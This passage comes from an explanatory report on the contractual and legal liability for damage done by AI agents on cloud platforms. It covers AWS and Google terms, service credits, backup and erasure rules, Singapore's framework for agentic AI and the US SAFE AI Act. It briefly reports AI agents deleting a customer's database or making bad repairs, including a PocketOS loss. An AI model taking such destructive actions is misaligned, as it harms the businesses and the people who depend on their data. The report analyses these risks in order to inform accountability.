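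Suppose the shop keeps daily snapshots for 90 days and erases a former customer's records on 1 March. The records remain in older snapshots until late May. If an agent damages the database on 20 March and the shop restores the snapshot from 28 February, the erased records return to the live database. The shop should keep a minimal list of erasures outside the snapshots and repeat those erasures after every restoration. It should also be able to justify keeping snapshots for 90 days.

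Data-protection law can also limit how long a customer keeps records of an agent's work. AWS's terms make the customer responsible for telling AWS when the law requires content stored by an AI service to be deleted. Article 26 of the AI Act requires logs from a high-risk system to be kept for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise. A recruitment agent's log would cause fewer problems if it recorded an applicant's reference number instead of the whole application.

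### What AWS and Google promise

The AWS Customer Agreement (2026), updated on 1 June, makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you". The only exception is activity caused by AWS's breach of the agreement. The customer is therefore responsible for what its agent does after misreading a task or finding an old token in a file.

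AWS's terms for its own agent are similar. The Service Terms classify the output of AWS's AI services, including DevOps Agent, as the customer's content, and the Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for their content. It's unclear whether "output" includes a command that the agent runs, but a repair plan that the customer approves probably counts. The Customer Agreement also replaces earlier "representations" about its subject, so AWS's promise that "nothing runs until you approve" may not bind the company unless the contract includes it.

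AWS accepts more risk for copyright claims over output from certain listed AI services. If someone sues a customer over such output, AWS will defend the claim and pay without a cap, subject to conditions. The list doesn't include DevOps Agent, and the promise doesn't cover deleted data for any service.

The customer is responsible for backups under the agreement. AWS gives most customers 30 days to retrieve their content after the agreement ends, if they have paid their bills. As of July 2026, Google Cloud's *Service Terms* gave customers in the European Economic Area who switch to another provider at least 30 days to recover data after migration, under the EU's Data Act. These retrieval periods don't restore a volume that an agent deleted while the account was open.

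Contracts give customers some protection against losing these controls. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material, generally available function that the customer uses, with exceptions such as emergencies. That should cover the Recycle Bin, but it doesn't cover previews such as Greenlight, which AWS can change or withdraw at any time.

Previews carry other risks. Google limits its liability for them to $25,000 or its usual cap, whichever is lower. Its data-processing terms don't apply to previews unless it says otherwise, and it tells customers not to use previews to process personal data. A tenant that let a preview agent edit customer records could therefore lack the contract that Article 28 of the GDPR requires. In its preview of payments by agents, AWS makes customers "solely responsible" for the transactions and expects them to add safeguards such as human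 approval.

A tenant should save a copy of the terms that apply on the day of an incident, because AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that AWS had revised the Service Terms again by 30 June. Tenants on Azure should look for the same clauses in their contracts with Microsoft.

### What a day's outage would cost

Suppose the shop pays AWS $300 a day, or $9,000 for a 30-day month. It takes one order a minute and makes a profit of $10 on each, so it would lose 1,440 orders and $14,400 in profit if it were offline for a day.

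AWS's Service Terms let a customer request a credit for charges that cover a period when a service was unavailable. The service level agreement for that service, which sets its promised availability, determines what counts as "unavailable".

| Cause of the outage | Credit under the general rule | Share of lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| An AWS service is unavailable all day | $300 | About 2% |
| The shop's own agent deletes its database | $0 | 0% |
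| AWS's agent makes a bad repair that the shop approved | Probably $0 | 0% |

The shop gets no credit for the deletion because the database service still works, even though the database is empty. It probably gets none for the bad repair either, if that repair breaks only the shop's own settings.

A service level agreement may provide more compensation. If it returned 30% of the month's charges for a full day's failure, the shop would receive $2,700, still less than a fifth of its lost profit.

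The shop is unlikely to recover the rest by suing, because its agreement with AWS excludes liability for lost profits, the value of the customer's content and, apart from service credits, unavailability. AWS also caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, but that is $108,000 here and would easily cover the loss. Raising the cap wouldn't help unless AWS also removed the exclusions. AWS acknowledges in the agreement that some laws don't allow a company to exclude certain kinds of liability.

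A provider has a reasonable argument for these limits. It can't know whether a $300-a-day account supports a hobby or a hospital, and it would charge everyone more if it had to insure every customer's profits. The argument is weaker when the provider's own agent caused the outage. In that case, a tenant with enough bargaining power should ask AWS to cover the cost of restoring its systems, which is easier to estimate than lost profit.

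### Singapore's framework and a US proposal

Singapore assigns accountability to the organisation that deploys an agent. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, announced its framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework recommends technical and other measures for deploying agents responsibly. One of its four parts is about making people "meaningfully accountable", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026).

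Organisations don't have to follow the framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). This applies even if another company built the agent, so a rental firm in Singapore couldn't dismiss a customer's complaint just by blaming its software vendor. The framework doesn't give the firm a claim against that vendor, so the firm needs a contract that does. An update on 20 May added material on third-party agents and on people's tendency to trust automated output too easily (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)).

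The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

If such a law had applied to PocketOS's loss, the drivers and rental firms might have had a claim against Anthropic, which developed the model. Whether PocketOS had a claim would be less clear, because it chose to use the agent and might not count as a third party. Railway would probably not be liable as a developer. Developer liability could give developers a stronger reason to make models check before they delete anything, but it would put little direct pressure on cloud platforms to offer a way to undo deletions.
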